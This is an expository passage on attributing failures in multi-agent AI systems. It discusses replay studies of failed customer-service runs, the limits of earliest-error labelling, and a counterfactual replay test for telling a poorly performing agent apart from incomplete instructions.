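Attribution methods generally assume that a failure can be traced to a particular step. Naagarajan and Streif tested this by replaying 596 failed single-agent customer-service runs. They looked for an action after which the correct result was no longer reachable, and found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the others, the agent stopped although it could still have completed the task. The labels in such cases usually place the fault where the agent stopped, which is by definition near the end. On three of the sets they tested, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

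The share of failures with such an action varied widely. It was 87.4% with a different model on telephone-support tasks, so the low figure doesn't hold for agents in general. But the double charge belongs with the runs that simply stopped, because nobody took an action that made the refund impossible.

Under the Who&When definition, which selects the earliest decisive error, a company might blame the sorting agent. If that agent had written "customer wants the duplicate $40 back" instead of "billing question", a writing agent with the power to approve refunds might have approved one. Correcting the writing agent's final step would also have worked, but that step came later. Selecting the earliest error is a reasonable way to get one label per run, but it doesn't show that the sorting agent was more at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed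 run can have several valid explanations, because there is often more than one correct way to do the task.

Blaming the sorting agent would also lead to a poor repair. The company might replace it with a better model, but choosing the new one for its reply time would again favor quick, vague labels. The cause is the company's choice of metric, and an attribution method that considers only the agents' actions can't identify it. Jin and colleagues, for example, explicitly consider only actions by a model. If no agent in the system can approve refunds, correcting any single step may achieve nothing, but the method will still select one as the cause.

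To check whether an agent is at fault, a designer can replace its step with the best work its written instructions allow and replay the rest. If the result improves, the agent did its job badly, and a better model or clearer guidance may help. If the system still fails when every agent's step is replaced this way at once, the instructions are missing something. In the double-charge case, even perfect work under the original job descriptions would leave the refund unapproved, so the company needs the equivalent of a safety lead.
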